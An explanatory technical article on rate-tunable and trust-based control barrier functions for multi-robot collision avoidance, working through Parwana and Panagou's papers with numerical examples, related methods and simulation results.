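# Rate-tunable and trust-based control barrier functions: the work of Hardik Parwana and Dimitra Panagou

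## How a barrier function limits a robot's approach to danger

Hardik Parwana was Dimitra Panagou's doctoral student at the University of Michigan, where they worked on controlling robots that must reach a goal without hitting anything. The standard method fixes in advance how fast a robot may approach danger, and they proposed that the robot adjust this limit while it runs. They also proposed that a robot moving among others set a separate limit for each neighbour, based on a score of how that neighbour moves, which they call trust.

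Both proposals modify the control barrier function (CBF), an existing tool that turns a rule about where a robot may be into a rule about how it may move at a given moment. A controller can check this second rule many times a second. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) takes its definition of a CBF from work that Aaron Ames and colleagues published in 2016.

### The barrier condition

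Control theorists describe a robot by its state x, the list of numbers (positions, headings, speeds) that fix its situation at one moment, and by its control u, the command that its motors receive. The state changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where the dot means rate of change over time, f gives the motion that happens without any command, and g gives the effect of the command.

A barrier function h assigns each state a number that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative in unsafe states. For collision avoidance, h is often the distance to an obstacle minus a minimum clearance. The safe set contains all states in which h is at least zero. The designer wants this set to be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

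The barrier condition secures that property by limiting how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number called the rate parameter. The larger h is, the faster the robot may lose safety margin. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall. In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022) base their safety proof on this fact and Nagumo's theorem, by which a system cannot leave a set if its motion never points outward at the set's boundary.

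The fastest decrease the condition allows is ḣ = −αh. The solution of that equation is h(0)e^(−αt), which decays towards zero but never reaches it. If a system always meets the condition, its h stays on or above this curve and so never reaches zero either.

The product αh is the simplest class-K function. Class-K functions are continuous, strictly increasing, and zero at zero. Others also work in the condition; h², for instance, allows a faster approach than αh far from danger and a slower one close to it. Parwana and Panagou mostly use the linear form, which has only one number to adjust.

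A barrier function is a *control* barrier function (CBF) only if, in every safe state, the robot can produce some control that meets the condition. This restricts the choice of function because motors and brakes have limits. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial on their group's work, puts the difficulty of finding a valid CBF for arbitrary dynamics first among the field's challenges.

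### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot stands 10 m from a wall and can set its own speed directly. Let h be its distance to the wall in metres. Then ḣ is minus the speed of approach, and the barrier condition limits that speed to α times the distance. At 10 m, the limit is 5 m/s if α = 0.5 and 20 m/s if α = 2. At 1 m, these limits drop to 0.5 m/s and 2 m/s.

Suppose the robot's desired speed is 5 m/s. With α = 0.5, the limit slows the robot from the start, and it takes about 4.6 seconds to get from 10 m to 1 m from the wall. With α = 2, the robot travels at full speed until it is 2.5 m from the wall and covers the same 9 m in about 2 seconds. The smaller value is conservative, meaning that it keeps the robot further from danger than safety requires, which slows its task.

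The larger α requires harder braking, because a robot moving at the limit decelerates at α times its current speed. At 5 m/s, that is 2.5 m/s² for α = 0.5, which is gentle braking, and 10 m/s² for α = 2, which is about the acceleration of gravity and more than most wheeled vehicles can manage. Both settings keep the robot off the wall in theory, but the second works only if the brakes can deliver that deceleration when the robot is 2.5 m from the wall.

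Conservatism is a bigger problem when a robot's neighbours move, because backing away from one of them may take the robot off its route. Parwana and colleagues give the example of a robot whose straight path a second robot is about to cross. The second robot is not adversarial but prioritises its own task. A badly chosen fixed α can force the first robot to turn back and stray far from its path, when it only needed to slow down, let the other pass and carry on. A larger α lets it slow down and continue instead, because the two robots are allowed to come closer together.

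### The safety filter

The barrier condition rules out some controls and leaves the rest open. To pick one, the usual controller works in two steps. It first computes a reference control, the command that would take the robot to its goal if there were nothing to hit. It then looks for the control closest to that reference among those that meet the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

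This second step is the safety filter, or CBF-QP. QP stands for quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints. Because u enters the robot's dynamics linearly, the constraint here is linear, so a computer can solve the problem again at every instant.

Suppose the wall robot's reference control is 8 m/s towards the wall from 10 m away. With α = 0.5 the filter cuts the command to 5 m/s, and with α = 2 it leaves it unchanged. The University of Michigan's *Safe Autonomy & Robot Safety*, an overview from Panagou's department, describes methods of this kind as a zone of safety around the robot that can override a command. That description is fair, except that the barrier condition also slows the robot as it approaches the edge of the zone, which a plain keep-out zone would let it reach at full speed.

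Garg and colleagues present a fuller version of the filter that includes the goal as a constraint. This constraint requires a control Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the robot is from its goal, to shrink at a set rate. A slack variable sets how far the filter may miss that rate, and the filter is penalized for using it. The barrier constraints have no slack, so the robot gives up progress toward the goal when it conflicts with safety.

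The filter also finds the best control for the present instant without considering later ones, which is why Garg and colleagues call such controls "myopic". A robot can choose the best permitted control at every step and still reach a state where no control is permitted. This weakness matters for Parwana and Panagou's later work.

### When constraints conflict

When a robot has one obstacle to avoid and no limits on its motors, some control nearly always satisfies the barrier condition. A robot with several neighbours has a constraint for each, and a single control has to satisfy them all. Parwana and Panagou call a set of CBFs compatible, at a given time and state, if at least one permitted control satisfies every constraint. A safety filter is feasible if its constraints are compatible; otherwise it has no solution and returns no control.

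Take an ego agent, the robot whose controller is being designed, on a straight line. It has a neighbour 1 m away on each side, and both neighbours are closing in at 1 m/s. Let u be the ego agent's velocity, positive to the right, and let each barrier function be the gap to one neighbour. The left gap changes at a rate of u − 1 and the right gap at −u − 1. With α = 0.8 and both gaps at 1 m, the two constraints are

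- left neighbour: u − 1 ≥ −0.8, so u ≥ 0.2
- right neighbour: −u − 1 ≥ −0.8, so u ≤ −0.2

No velocity u satisfies both conditions. With α = 1.2, the same steps give u ≥ −0.2 and u ≤ 0.2, so any velocity in that range satisfies both, including zero.

The first case was infeasible even though the ego agent had no speed limit and a full metre free on either side. With several constraints, the choice of α alone can make the filter infeasible, and Parwana and colleagues note that this can happen even if the control is unbounded and every h is far above zero.

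The two constraints can also use different values of α. If the ego agent keeps 0.8 for the left neighbour and uses 1.2 for the right, the requirements become u ≥ 0.2 and u ≤ 0.2, and moving right at 0.2 m/s satisfies both. The agent can be more cautious toward the left neighbour because it is less cautious toward the right one. Some earlier methods merge all the barrier functions into one, for instance through a smoothed minimum, and so can't set α separately for each neighbour. Parwana and Panagou keep the functions separate to shape the response to each neighbour.

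Constraints that are compatible at one moment can also become incompatible soon after. If the ego agent stays in the middle while its neighbours keep coming, a shared α has to be at least 1 divided by the gap in metres. The value 1.2 therefore fails after about a sixth of a second, when the gaps have shrunk to 83 cm. If the neighbours then stop half a metre away on each side, nobody collides, and a filter with α = 2 stays feasible throughout, but one with α = 1.2 becomes infeasible before they stop. If the neighbours never stop, the ego agent is hit after one second whatever α it uses. A designer who must fix α beforehand has to guess what the neighbours will do.

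### Robots that control acceleration

In the examples so far, the robot sets its speed directly. A car's driver or computer controls acceleration, which changes the speed over time. If h is the distance to an obstacle, ḣ depends on the car's speed but not its acceleration, so the filter cannot use the barrier condition to choose an acceleration. The acceleration appears only in the second derivative of h. The relative degree of h is the number of times h must be differentiated before the control appears. It is one for the robot that sets its speed and two for the car.

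The usual remedy is to apply the barrier idea twice. The designer forms a second function, ψ = ḣ + α₁h, which for a car facing a wall is the gap between the speed limit and the actual speed. The filter then requires ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ, which contains the acceleration. Suppose a car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, with α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 1. Its speed limit is 5 m/s, so ψ = 1. The limit is dropping by 2 m/s every second as the car advances, and ψ may fall by no more than 1 m/s every second, so the car must already brake at 1 m/s² or harder. Each further degree adds another rate parameter for the designer to choose.

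### The authors and their papers

Panagou trained as a mechanical engineer at the National Technical University of Athens and joined the University of Michigan in 2014. On her university page, *Dimitra Panagou*, she gives her interests as "safe and resilient (secure) autonomy in complex missions" and says her group pursues "provably correct solutions" to safety-critical problems. In the abstract of a 2020 talk, the University of Michigan's *Chair's Distinguished Lecture*, she listed constraints on state and time, adversarial or faulty information, environmental uncertainty and scalability as open challenges for systems of many robots. In March 2023 she gave a talk on trust, Georgia Tech's *Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Multi-Agent Safety via Trust Adaptation* (2023). She and her co-authors use the word "trust" narrowly. In the published abstract of their 2022 paper, Parwana and colleagues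 explain an agent's belief about how cooperative others are as a belief about how much they contribute to maintaining safety.

Parwana became Panagou's doctoral student in 2020 and defended his thesis in 2024. Her research group, the DASC Lab, lists him on its page *Hardik Parwana* as a robotics engineer at Applied Intuition. The two wrote the trust paper with Aquib Mustafa, then at the industrial automation firm Sensia, and presented it at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in Cancún in December 2022. It introduced the trust score and rate-tunable CBFs, whose class-K parameters change over time by a designed rule, but left limits on the control input to future work. A March 2023 preprint by Parwana and Panagou revised the definition of rate-tunable CBFs and extended the method to robots with limited controls and to barrier functions of higher relative degree. Parwana and Panagou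 (2025) published this work as *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* at the American Control Conference in Denver that July.

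## Changing the rate while the robot runs

Parwana and Panagou avoid having to guess a rate in advance by treating α as part of the system's state. The robot's position and speed change according to its dynamics, and α gets dynamics of its own:

α̇ = φ(x, α)

The designer chooses the update rule φ. A barrier function that works with an α updated this way is called a rate-tunable CBF, or RT-CBF. At each instant, the safety filter takes the current value of α as given and solves the same quadratic program as before. Garg and colleagues point out that the derivative the designer sets never appears in the filter's constraint, so the designer can work on the control and the update rule separately. For a car that controls its acceleration, the constraint contains α₁, its first derivative and α₂, while the designer sets the second derivative of α₁ and the first derivative of α₂.

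### Why safety can survive a changing rate

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so αh is zero for every finite α and the barrier condition stops h from falling. Changing α therefore alters how fast the robot may approach the edge but never lets it cross.

The exponential curve that h cannot fall below leads to the same conclusion and also shows where it can fail. With a changing α, its exponent contains the accumulated total of α over time:

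h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−∫α dt)

If α never exceeds 10, the right-hand side is at least h(0)e^(−10t), which is always positive. Without an upper limit on α, the integral can become infinite within a few seconds, which reduces the bound to zero.

### Two definitions

Parwana and colleagues first defined an RT-CBF in 2022 for robots with unlimited control. They required that, for every state and every real value of α, some control satisfy the barrier condition. This is a severe demand because α can be negative, in which case h must increase. With α = −5, a robot 10 m from a wall would have to retreat at 50 m/s. They proved that a filter with a single such constraint keeps the safe set forward invariant, and noted that limited controls would probably require a restricted range for α.

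The 2023 definition includes the control limits and keeps α in a compact (closed and bounded) set, such as all values from 0.1 to 10. For every safe starting state, this set must contain a starting value of α from which a permitted control can meet the condition at all later times. An ordinary CBF is the special case in which α is constant and the same for every starting state.

Choosing α separately for each start can help even if α then stays constant. Suppose the wall robot of the last section can brake at up to 2.5 m/s². If it starts 10 m away at 5 m/s, α = 0.5 works and requires exactly that deceleration. If it starts 2 m away at 1.5 m/s, α = 0.5 fails at once, because it allows only 1 m/s at that distance. α = 0.75 works for this second start and requires little more than 1 m/s² of braking. But from the first start, α = 0.75 would let the robot hold 5 m/s until it was 6.7 m from the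 wall, and would then require 3.75 m/s², which is more than its brakes can provide.

Parwana and Panagou acknowledge that their definition gives no way to find the compact set. The ordinary definition likewise assumes a suitable class-K function without giving a way to find one.

### What the 2023 theorem proves

Parwana and Panagou proved that a system stays within all its safe sets if and only if some control signal keeps its barrier functions compatible RT-CBFs at all times. They assumed that every safe trajectory stays within a bounded region.

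Sufficiency holds because the parameters stay in a compact set. One fixed class-K function therefore allows h to fall at least as fast as any of the parameter values does, and the usual argument for fixed functions applies. For necessity, the proof starts from an arbitrary safe trajectory and defines a function of r whose value is the fastest rate at which h falls while h is at most r. Any class-K function that lies above this one satisfies the barrier condition along the whole trajectory.

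The necessity argument derives the rates from a given safe trajectory. It proves that suitable rates exist but gives no rule for updating them while the robot is still looking for a safe trajectory.

The choice of class-K function also matters. A car that brakes steadily at 2 m/s² and stops exactly at a wall is safe. With the linear form, α must be at least the car's speed divided by its distance to the wall, which is 1 per second at 4 m, 2 at 1 m and 20 at 1 cm. No bounded α allows this stop, but a class-K function proportional to √h does.

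A second result concerns performance. By choosing α, a designer can bring the filter's output as close as possible to a desired safe control. The right value is the rate at which h would fall under the desired control, divided by h. If the wall robot's reference command is 8 m/s at 10 m, then α = 0.3 produces 3 m/s and α = 0.6 produces 6 m/s. A fixed class-K function allows only one top speed at 10 m, whatever else is happening. The method works only when the desired control is safer than the reference, because the filter never makes a command less safe. (The 2023 preprint's formula for α has factors of √2 that do not appear in the filter's exact solution.)

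### A pursuer the robot cannot outrun

Suppose a pursuer closes at 2 m/s on an ego agent that can retreat at no more than 1 m/s, and the gap h is 4 m. Even at full retreat the gap shrinks by 1 m every second, so the barrier condition becomes −1 ≥ −αh, or

α ≥ 1/h

The smallest feasible α is 0.25 at the start, 1 after three seconds, when the gap is 1 m, and 10 when the gap is 10 cm. The pursuer hits the ego agent after four seconds. A rule that raised α just enough would have kept the filter feasible until the collision.

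The filter can therefore be feasible at each instant without guaranteeing safety. The guarantee depends on the upper limit on α, and in this case no finite limit is high enough. If the designer caps α at 10, the filter becomes infeasible after 3.9 seconds, which reveals the problem a tenth of a second before the collision but does not prevent it. Under the 2023 definition, the gap is not an RT-CBF in this case.

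Parwana and colleagues described such a case in 2022. An agent surrounded by adversaries, with no way out, has to keep raising α until h reaches zero, "and then collision is unavoidable". They expected that if the agent had an escape direction, at least one rate could stop rising before h reached zero, but they left the proof to later work.

In their 2022 preprint, they also give a minimum rate at which each α must rise to keep several constraints feasible, though they claim a solution only until some h reaches zero. Even that claim is doubtful, because the printed formula for the minimum rate has the wrong sign for a worst case. It is calculated as if motion adds to the margin, when the worst case is motion that uses up the margin as fast as possible, so meeting the printed bound would not ensure feasibility.

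### The update algorithm

In 2023 Parwana and Panagou took a more direct route and computed the required rate itself. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Solve the safety filter with the current rates and apply the resulting control.
2. Use the dynamics to predict the state one time step later.
3. Find the lowest rates at which the filter will be feasible in that state.
4. Set each new rate to the larger of this floor and the desired rate.

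With one constraint, the floor is the slowest fall of h that the robot can achieve, divided by h. In the pursuer example this is 1/h. With several constraints, the algorithm solves a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, to find a control and a set of rates that together satisfy every constraint, with the smallest possible sum of rates. Raising a rate only loosens its own constraint, so the control found in step 3 still works if step 4 raises some of the rates. The algorithm can also multiply the floor by a factor of at least 1 to avoid running at the limit of feasibility.

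When a neighbour closes in on the ego agent at 1 m/s from each side and both gaps are 1 m, the two rates must add up to at least 2. If the right gap is only 0.9 m, the program puts all the relaxation on the left, so the floors become 2 for the left neighbour and 0 for the right. The matching control moves the ego agent left at 1 m/s, away from the nearer neighbour. The left gap then closes at 2 m/s, and after a twentieth of a second it becomes the smaller one and the floors swap. The desired rates prevent this repeated switching if they are high enough.

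The designer can choose any rule for the desired rate, including one based on how a neighbour moves, which is how the method incorporates trust. If the rule gives too low a rate, the floor corrects it. But the algorithm plans only one step ahead and sets no upper limit on the rate. It would keep raising α against the pursuer, through 0.25, 1 and 10, until the collision. Parwana and Panagou call their design methods suboptimal and heuristic, and they name longer-range prediction as future work.

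### Two tests with a single robot

In the first simulation, Parwana and Panagou placed the ego agent between two other agents whose movements were known in advance. The space between those two shrank and then stayed constant, while the reference control steered the ego agent towards a fixed point. Parwana and Panagou tested one version that controlled the ego agent's speed and another that controlled its acceleration, and gave the fixed and adaptive filters the same initial rates. When the ego agent started at −0.5, some fixed filters became infeasible before the end of the 5.5-second simulation, but the adaptive filter stayed feasible throughout.

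They then varied the starting position of the acceleration-controlled agent from −1.95 to 3.0. They counted a run as a failure if the filter became infeasible or if h fell to zero, in which case α grows without bound, as it does with the pursuer. With adaptation, the agent took longer to fail and avoided failure from a wider range of starting positions, but it still failed from some.

In the second simulation, of cruise control, a 1,650 kg car travelling at 20 m/s started 100 m behind a leader travelling at 10 m/s, which slowed during the first 10 seconds. The car's target speed was 24 m/s, its minimum distance was 10 m, and its acceleration and braking were limited to 0.4 times gravity. The fixed-rate filter became infeasible before the 50-second simulation ended. The adaptive filter stayed feasible, and the car closed to the minimum distance and held it. Only α₂ for the distance constraint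 had to change. It rose from 0.7 as the car neared its braking limit, and the desired-rate rule later brought it back down.

A safe control existed in this test. If the car had braked at once, it could have matched the leader's speed after closing the gap by about 15 m, even with the leader braking too, and it had 90 m to spare. The fixed rates let the car approach until it needed to brake harder than it could. Adapting the rates can correct a bad choice like this one, but it can't help when the robot's limits leave no safe control, as with the pursuer.

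### Other ways to adjust the rate

Xiao, Belta and Cassandras had already proposed adaptive CBFs, in which a changing penalty multiplies a fixed class-K function. They kept the penalty from becoming negative by treating it as a barrier function too. Parwana and Panagou note that this method handles one barrier function at a time, while theirs handles several and accepts any family of class-K functions with adjustable parameters. The earlier method also chooses the control and a derivative of the penalty together, whereas the RT-CBF filter chooses only the control.

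Another difference concerns moving obstacles. For adaptive CBFs, a small enough class-K parameter leads to feasibility when the surroundings are static, because a robot can always stay in a small, safe region. Parwana and Panagou point out that this need not hold when the constraints change over time, since a pursuer can reach a robot even if it stays in such a region.

Optimal-decay CBFs dispense with the update rule. The filter picks the control and a multiplier ω on the class-K function at the same time:

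minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² + p(ω − ω₀)² subject to ḣ ≥ −ωα(h) and ω ≥ ω₀

The weight p sets how strongly the filter penalizes deviations from the default value ω₀. An earlier study showed that this filter has a solution everywhere inside the safe set. That result does not guarantee safety, because the pursuer example also has a solution at every gap above zero.

Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, supplied the missing condition at the boundary of the safe set. Wherever h is zero and the control cannot influence it, h must be rising on its own. A designer can check this without searching for a class-K function. They also proved that, for a system with well-behaved dynamics, such a multiplier exists if and only if the safe set is forward invariant. They did not need to assume compactness, because the multiplier can vary with the state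 and be as large as each state requires.

They illustrate the benefit with an object that controls its acceleration and must keep its position x between −1 and 1. They build the filter's barrier function from the safety constraint 1 − x² in the usual way for relative degree two. At the midpoint, the control has no immediate effect on this function. The function has the same value there at any speed, but the rate of decrease that the filter has to allow grows with the square of the speed. No fixed class-K function therefore works for all speeds. In their simulation, the standard filter's command became unbounded near the midpoint, while the optimal-decay filter's command stayed well-behaved.

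Ong and colleagues name the assumption of unlimited control as the main limitation of their results. Their results therefore don't cover the pursuer example, where the ego agent's control is limited. With limited control, some permitted command must be able to stop h from falling at the edge of the safe set. The ego agent has no such command, because the gap is still shrinking at 1 m/s when it reaches zero.

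### Checking a rate before using it

Panagou's group has since returned to the question of how to design the update rule. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025, revised June 2026), Kim, Kee and Panagou call the systematic design of such rules "a challenging open problem". Their method, online adaptive CBF, tests many candidate rates and rejects those that would cause trouble within a set time.

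A candidate rate passes if the robot could hold it constant over the whole prediction period without violating the barrier conditions. The robot then uses it for less than that period before checking again, so it never uses a rate for longer than it was checked. In the pursuer example, with the ego agent retreating at full speed, a one-second check would require α to be at least 1/3 at the start. No rate would pass once the gap was down to 1 m, one second before the collision. The one-step algorithm would still be raising α at that point.

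Because simulating every candidate on board would take too long, Kim and colleagues trained three neural networks on simulated runs to predict each candidate's risk and progress. The method discards a candidate if the networks' predictions differ too much or if, for any network, the average of the worst 5 per cent of predicted outcomes is too risky. It then uses the remaining candidate with the best predicted progress. The assurance is therefore statistical and depends on how well the training runs cover the situations the robot meets.

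They compared the method with fixed rates and with optimal decay in 100 simulated trials per system. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a collision or an infeasible filter, and the mean time to the goal in successful trials. They did not report collisions and infeasibility separately.

| System | Low fixed rates | High fixed rates | Optimal decay | Online adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
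| Unicycle | 0%, 31.1 s | 39%, 10.3 s | 39%, 32.3 s | 0%, 10.8 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 1%, 29.2 s | 4%, 11.6 s | 9%, none arrived | 0%, 16.8 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 0%, 24.6 s | 21%, 12.5 s | not tested | 0%, 15.1 s |
| Bicycle model | 0%, 19.9 s | 84%, 4.2 s | 21%, 5.2 s | 1%, 9.8 s |

The adaptive method was nearly as safe as low fixed rates, or slightly safer, and took about a third to two thirds as long. On the bicycle model, the robot had no failures with low fixed rates but reached its goal in only 85 of 100 trials, compared with 99 with the adaptive method.

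Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from a difference in filters. The optimal-decay filter in the table accounts only for the present instant, while the adaptive method used a filter that plans several steps ahead on the first three systems. When Kim and colleagues gave optimal decay a planning filter too, its failure rates on those systems fell to 0, 4 and 0 per cent, but it still took between 22 and 30 seconds on average.

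Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. All the trials were simulations, and the moving obstacles in the bicycle test kept a constant velocity, so none of them reacted to the robot.

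## Measuring trust from a neighbour's motion

For robots that move among others, Parwana and Panagou use each neighbour's trust score to update the α for that neighbour.

### Cooperative, uncooperative and adversarial agents

In 2022, Parwana and colleagues sorted neighbours into three classes, according to how a neighbour's motion affects the barrier function h that the ego agent keeps for it:

- A cooperative agent, given how the ego agent moves, always chooses its control so that ḣ ≥ −αh holds for some positive α.
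- An uncooperative agent moves in a way that depends only on its own state, and disregards the ego agent.
- An adversarial agent always moves so that its own contribution to ḣ is zero or negative, wherever the two agents are.

The first agent prioritizes safety, the second prioritizes its own task, and the third tries to collide. In the notes to their *Adversary-CBF* simulation code, Parwana and Panagou paraphrase the uncooperative attitude as "Stay away from me and you won't be harmed!"

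The formal definitions of adversarial, uncooperative and cooperative agents overlap, and a parked robot can meet all three. It is adversarial because it contributes nothing to ḣ, and uncooperative because it disregards the ego agent. It is also cooperative while the gap is above zero and the ego agent's speed is limited, because a large enough α then satisfies the barrier condition.

The last argument also applies to moving neighbours. If a robot is 2 m away and the gap is closing at 6 m/s, the condition holds with α = 3. Any agent of bounded speed therefore counts as cooperative until it reaches the boundary, even if it is heading straight for the ego agent. A stricter reading would require one fixed α for the whole encounter, which would exclude a robot that hits the ego agent. But then nobody could apply the label until the encounter was over.

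In 2023, Parwana and Panagou replaced the three definitions with two labels for behaviour at a single moment. A neighbour is cooperative if its own motion contributes zero or more to ḣ, and noncooperative otherwise. The parked robot, which contributes zero, is now cooperative. The labels don't account for the ego agent's motion, so a slower car behind the ego agent is noncooperative even though the gap is widening, because the car's motion alone would shorten it. A car ahead is cooperative even while the ego agent is catching up with it.

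Parwana and Panagou state that these labels do not classify intentions. In their example, a harmless agent moves towards the ego agent because a third agent is approaching it, and the ego agent may perceive the harmless agent as noncooperative. Parwana and colleagues had described a similar case in 2022, and added that two agents may use different clearances and different values of α. A neighbour can therefore meet its own safety standard but not the ego agent's. For these reasons, they graded neighbours' motion on a continuous scale instead of trying to sort neighbours into classes while the robots run.

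Other researchers had already built robots that estimate what those around them are doing. Parwana and colleagues mention an intent filter for soccer-playing robots, which compared movements with predefined templates, and a network that predicted trust from records of robot performance and human intervention. They object that these systems used trust for monitoring, whereas in their own design it changes the constraint that determines the robot's next command.

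### The motions an ego agent can answer

The first part of the score measures how much room a neighbour leaves the ego agent. Let v be the neighbour's velocity and A the gradient of h with respect to the neighbour's position. The neighbour then contributes Av to ḣ. If h is a distance, Av is the speed at which the neighbour moves directly away, and it is negative when the neighbour approaches.

Let M be the most that the ego agent can contribute to ḣ while still meeting its constraints for all its other neighbours. A linear program finds this number. The ego agent can satisfy the barrier condition for this neighbour only if

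Av ≥ b, where b = −αh − M

For a neighbour moving on a flat floor, this inequality splits all possible velocities along a straight line. The velocities on one side form a half-space of motions that the ego agent can answer. If the neighbour's velocity falls on the other side, the safety filter is infeasible. The constraint margin is how far the neighbour's motion is from making that happen:

margin = Av − b = Av + αh + M

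Both preprints describe the margin this way in words, but their formulas have inconsistent signs. Parwana and colleagues write b − Av, which is negative for exactly the motions that the ego agent can respond to. Parwana and Panagou write Av + b, which shrinks as the gap grows.

The margin depends on the neighbour, but also on the gap, the ego agent's current α and, through M, the positions of all the other agents. M must also have an upper limit, because an ego agent that could retreat at any speed could offset any approach.

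A function such as tanh(β × margin), where β is a scaling factor, converts the margin to a score between 0 and 1. The ego agent has no access to its neighbours' dynamics or controls, so in the 2022 version it estimates each neighbour's velocity within an error bound. It then uses the least safe velocity within that bound.

### Comparing a motion with what was expected

Many velocities leave the same margin. Parwana and Panagou compare a neighbour that heads straight for the ego agent at 2 m/s with one that approaches faster but at an angle. At 45° to the direct line, for example, the second neighbour would need to travel at about 2.8 m/s to shorten the gap equally fast. They want the ego agent to trust the second neighbour more, either because the ego agent expected that direction of travel or because the neighbour is not heading straight for it.

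The second part of the score therefore compares the neighbour's direction with an expected one. The ego agent measures both angles from the direction in which h rises fastest, which is directly away from it when h is a distance:

direction score = f(expected angle / actual angle)

Here f is an increasing function with values from 0 to 1. A ratio above 1 means the neighbour is moving more safely than expected. If the ego agent does not know where a neighbour is going, it assumes the worst case, a head-on course at 180°. With f = tanh, a neighbour that does come head-on then scores 0.76, one 45° off that course scores 0.87, and one moving sideways scores 0.96.

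Parwana and Panagou write that the algorithm will learn over time that such a neighbour is not coming for the ego agent. But the score depends only on the neighbour's present motion, and the formula never revises the expected direction. Past behaviour matters only through α, which accumulates the effect of earlier scores.

Using a ratio also has the awkward consequence that a neighbour moving away can get a lower direction score than one coming head-on. If the ego agent expects a neighbour to leave at 10° from the direction directly away and it leaves at 20°, its score is 0.46. A neighbour that comes head-on, as the ego agent expected, scores 0.76. The ratio is undefined for a parked robot, which has no direction of motion.

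### From the score to the rate

The trust score ρ combines the two parts. The designer sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for the margin score, and the formula has two cases:

- If the margin score is at or above the threshold, ρ = (margin score − threshold) × direction score.
- If it is below the threshold, ρ = (margin score − threshold) × (1 − direction score).

The margin alone determines the sign of ρ. A good direction score strengthens trust when ρ is positive and weakens distrust when ρ is negative. Parwana and colleagues interpret 1 as absolute belief that a neighbour is cooperative and −1 as absolute belief that it is adversarial, but the formula never reaches either value. With a threshold of 0.5, ρ stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

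They were also concerned that switching between the two cases would break the continuity conditions of their safety proof, and suggested smoothing the switch with a sigmoid. The switch itself does not break these conditions, because both expressions are zero at the threshold, so the score has a kink there but no jump.

The score then sets the rate of change of α:

α̇ = f_α(ρ)

where f_α is an increasing function. A positive value raises α and relaxes the constraint, and a negative value lowers α and tightens it. For a robot that controls its acceleration, the ego agent computes a score for each rate parameter. It updates α₁ first, because the margin for α₂ depends on how fast α₁ is changing.

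This rule contains a feedback loop. Because the margin includes αh, a higher α increases the margin, which increases trust and raises α further. In the same way, distrust lowers α, which reduces the margin and lowers trust further.

### A head-on approach

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the papers. Let h be the distance between two robots minus 1 m. As in the pursuer example, the neighbour approaches head-on at 2 m/s and the ego agent can retreat at up to 1 m/s, so the margin is αh + 1 − 2, or αh − 1. The margin score is tanh(0.5 × margin), with a threshold of 0.5. The direction score is 0.76 because the ego agent expects a head-on course. The table keeps α at 0.8 in every row to show how the trust score would change it.

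| Gap h | Constraint margin | Trust score ρ | Effect of the score on α | Lowest feasible α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.2 | 0.23 | raises it | 0.25 |
| 1.5 m | 0.2 | −0.10 | lowers it | 0.67 |
| 1 m | −0.2 | none | none | 1.0 |

At 4 m, the margin score is tanh(1.1), or 0.80, which is 0.30 above the threshold. Multiplying by 0.76 gives a trust score of 0.23. The ego agent therefore relaxes its constraint towards a robot heading straight at it, because there is still plenty of room. At 1.5 m, the margin score is 0.10, which is 0.40 below the threshold. Multiplying by 0.24 gives a trust score of about −0.10, so the ego agent tightens the constraint. At 1 m, the filter is already infeasible with α = 0.8, and the trust formula does not cover negative margins.

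The score changes sign at a gap of about 2.6 m, and the filter becomes infeasible at 1.25 m. Between these gaps, distrust lowers α while the lowest feasible α rises, so the trust rule moves the filter towards infeasibility. In the 2023 algorithm, the lowest feasible α overrides the trust rule. To calculate it, the ego agent needs to know each neighbour's next velocity, so Parwana and Panagou assume a known limit on how much a velocity can change in one time step.

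The control loop that Parwana and colleagues published in 2022 has no such correction. It updates α by the trust rule alone, although the paper separately derives a minimum rate of increase.

Distrust works better against a slow neighbour. If the neighbour approaches at 0.5 m/s, the ego agent can always outpace it, and the score turns negative only at 0.75 m. A falling α then makes the ego agent retreat sooner, and the filter stays feasible even if α falls to zero. Parwana and Panagou say that a fast adversarial agent should ideally get a more conservative response than a slow one. The score ranks the two in that order, since at 1.5 m the slow neighbour scores 0.15 and the fast one −0.10. But against the fast neighbour, the ego agent can become much more conservative only while the gap is large, and at that stage the score makes it less conservative.

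In the same example, the neighbour's trust score also depends heavily on α and on where other robots are. At 4 m, the fast neighbour gets positive trust if α is above about 0.52 and negative trust if α is below that, even though its motion is the same. If α is 0.8 again and a stationary robot is 0.5 m behind the ego agent, the constraint for that robot, also with α = 0.8, limits the ego agent's retreat to 0.4 m/s. This reduces the margin for the approaching neighbour from 2.2 to 1.6 and its trust score from 0.23 to 0.12.

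### Three robots and a chaser

In the 2022 simulation, three ego agents were meant to travel along parallel straight lines to their goals. They were unicycles, robots that drive forwards and turn but cannot slide sideways. Two uncooperative robots crossed their paths at constant speed, and an adversarial robot chased one of the three at a reported rate of 1 m/s. The ego agents had no information about what kind of robot any other was, and every α started at 0.8.

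With trust-based rates, the ego agents stayed near their straight paths and reached their goals in the time allowed. With α fixed at 0.8, they strayed and did not arrive. Both versions predicted the neighbours' motion in the same way, by assuming that a velocity changes by at most 10 per cent in each step of 0.05 seconds. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, that allows an acceleration of 2 m/s². (Taken literally, it also means that a parked robot never starts to move.)

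The notes to the code describe a second baseline, with a fixed α about three times as large. Parwana and Panagou include it for readers who think a large constant would work as well, but they give no figures for it.

The chased robot's trust in the chaser started out positive. Parwana and colleagues attribute this to the starting value of 0.8, which they say is already very conservative. Their formula does not support that explanation, because a lower α reduces the margin and so reduces trust. The initial distance is a more likely cause, as in the first row of the table.

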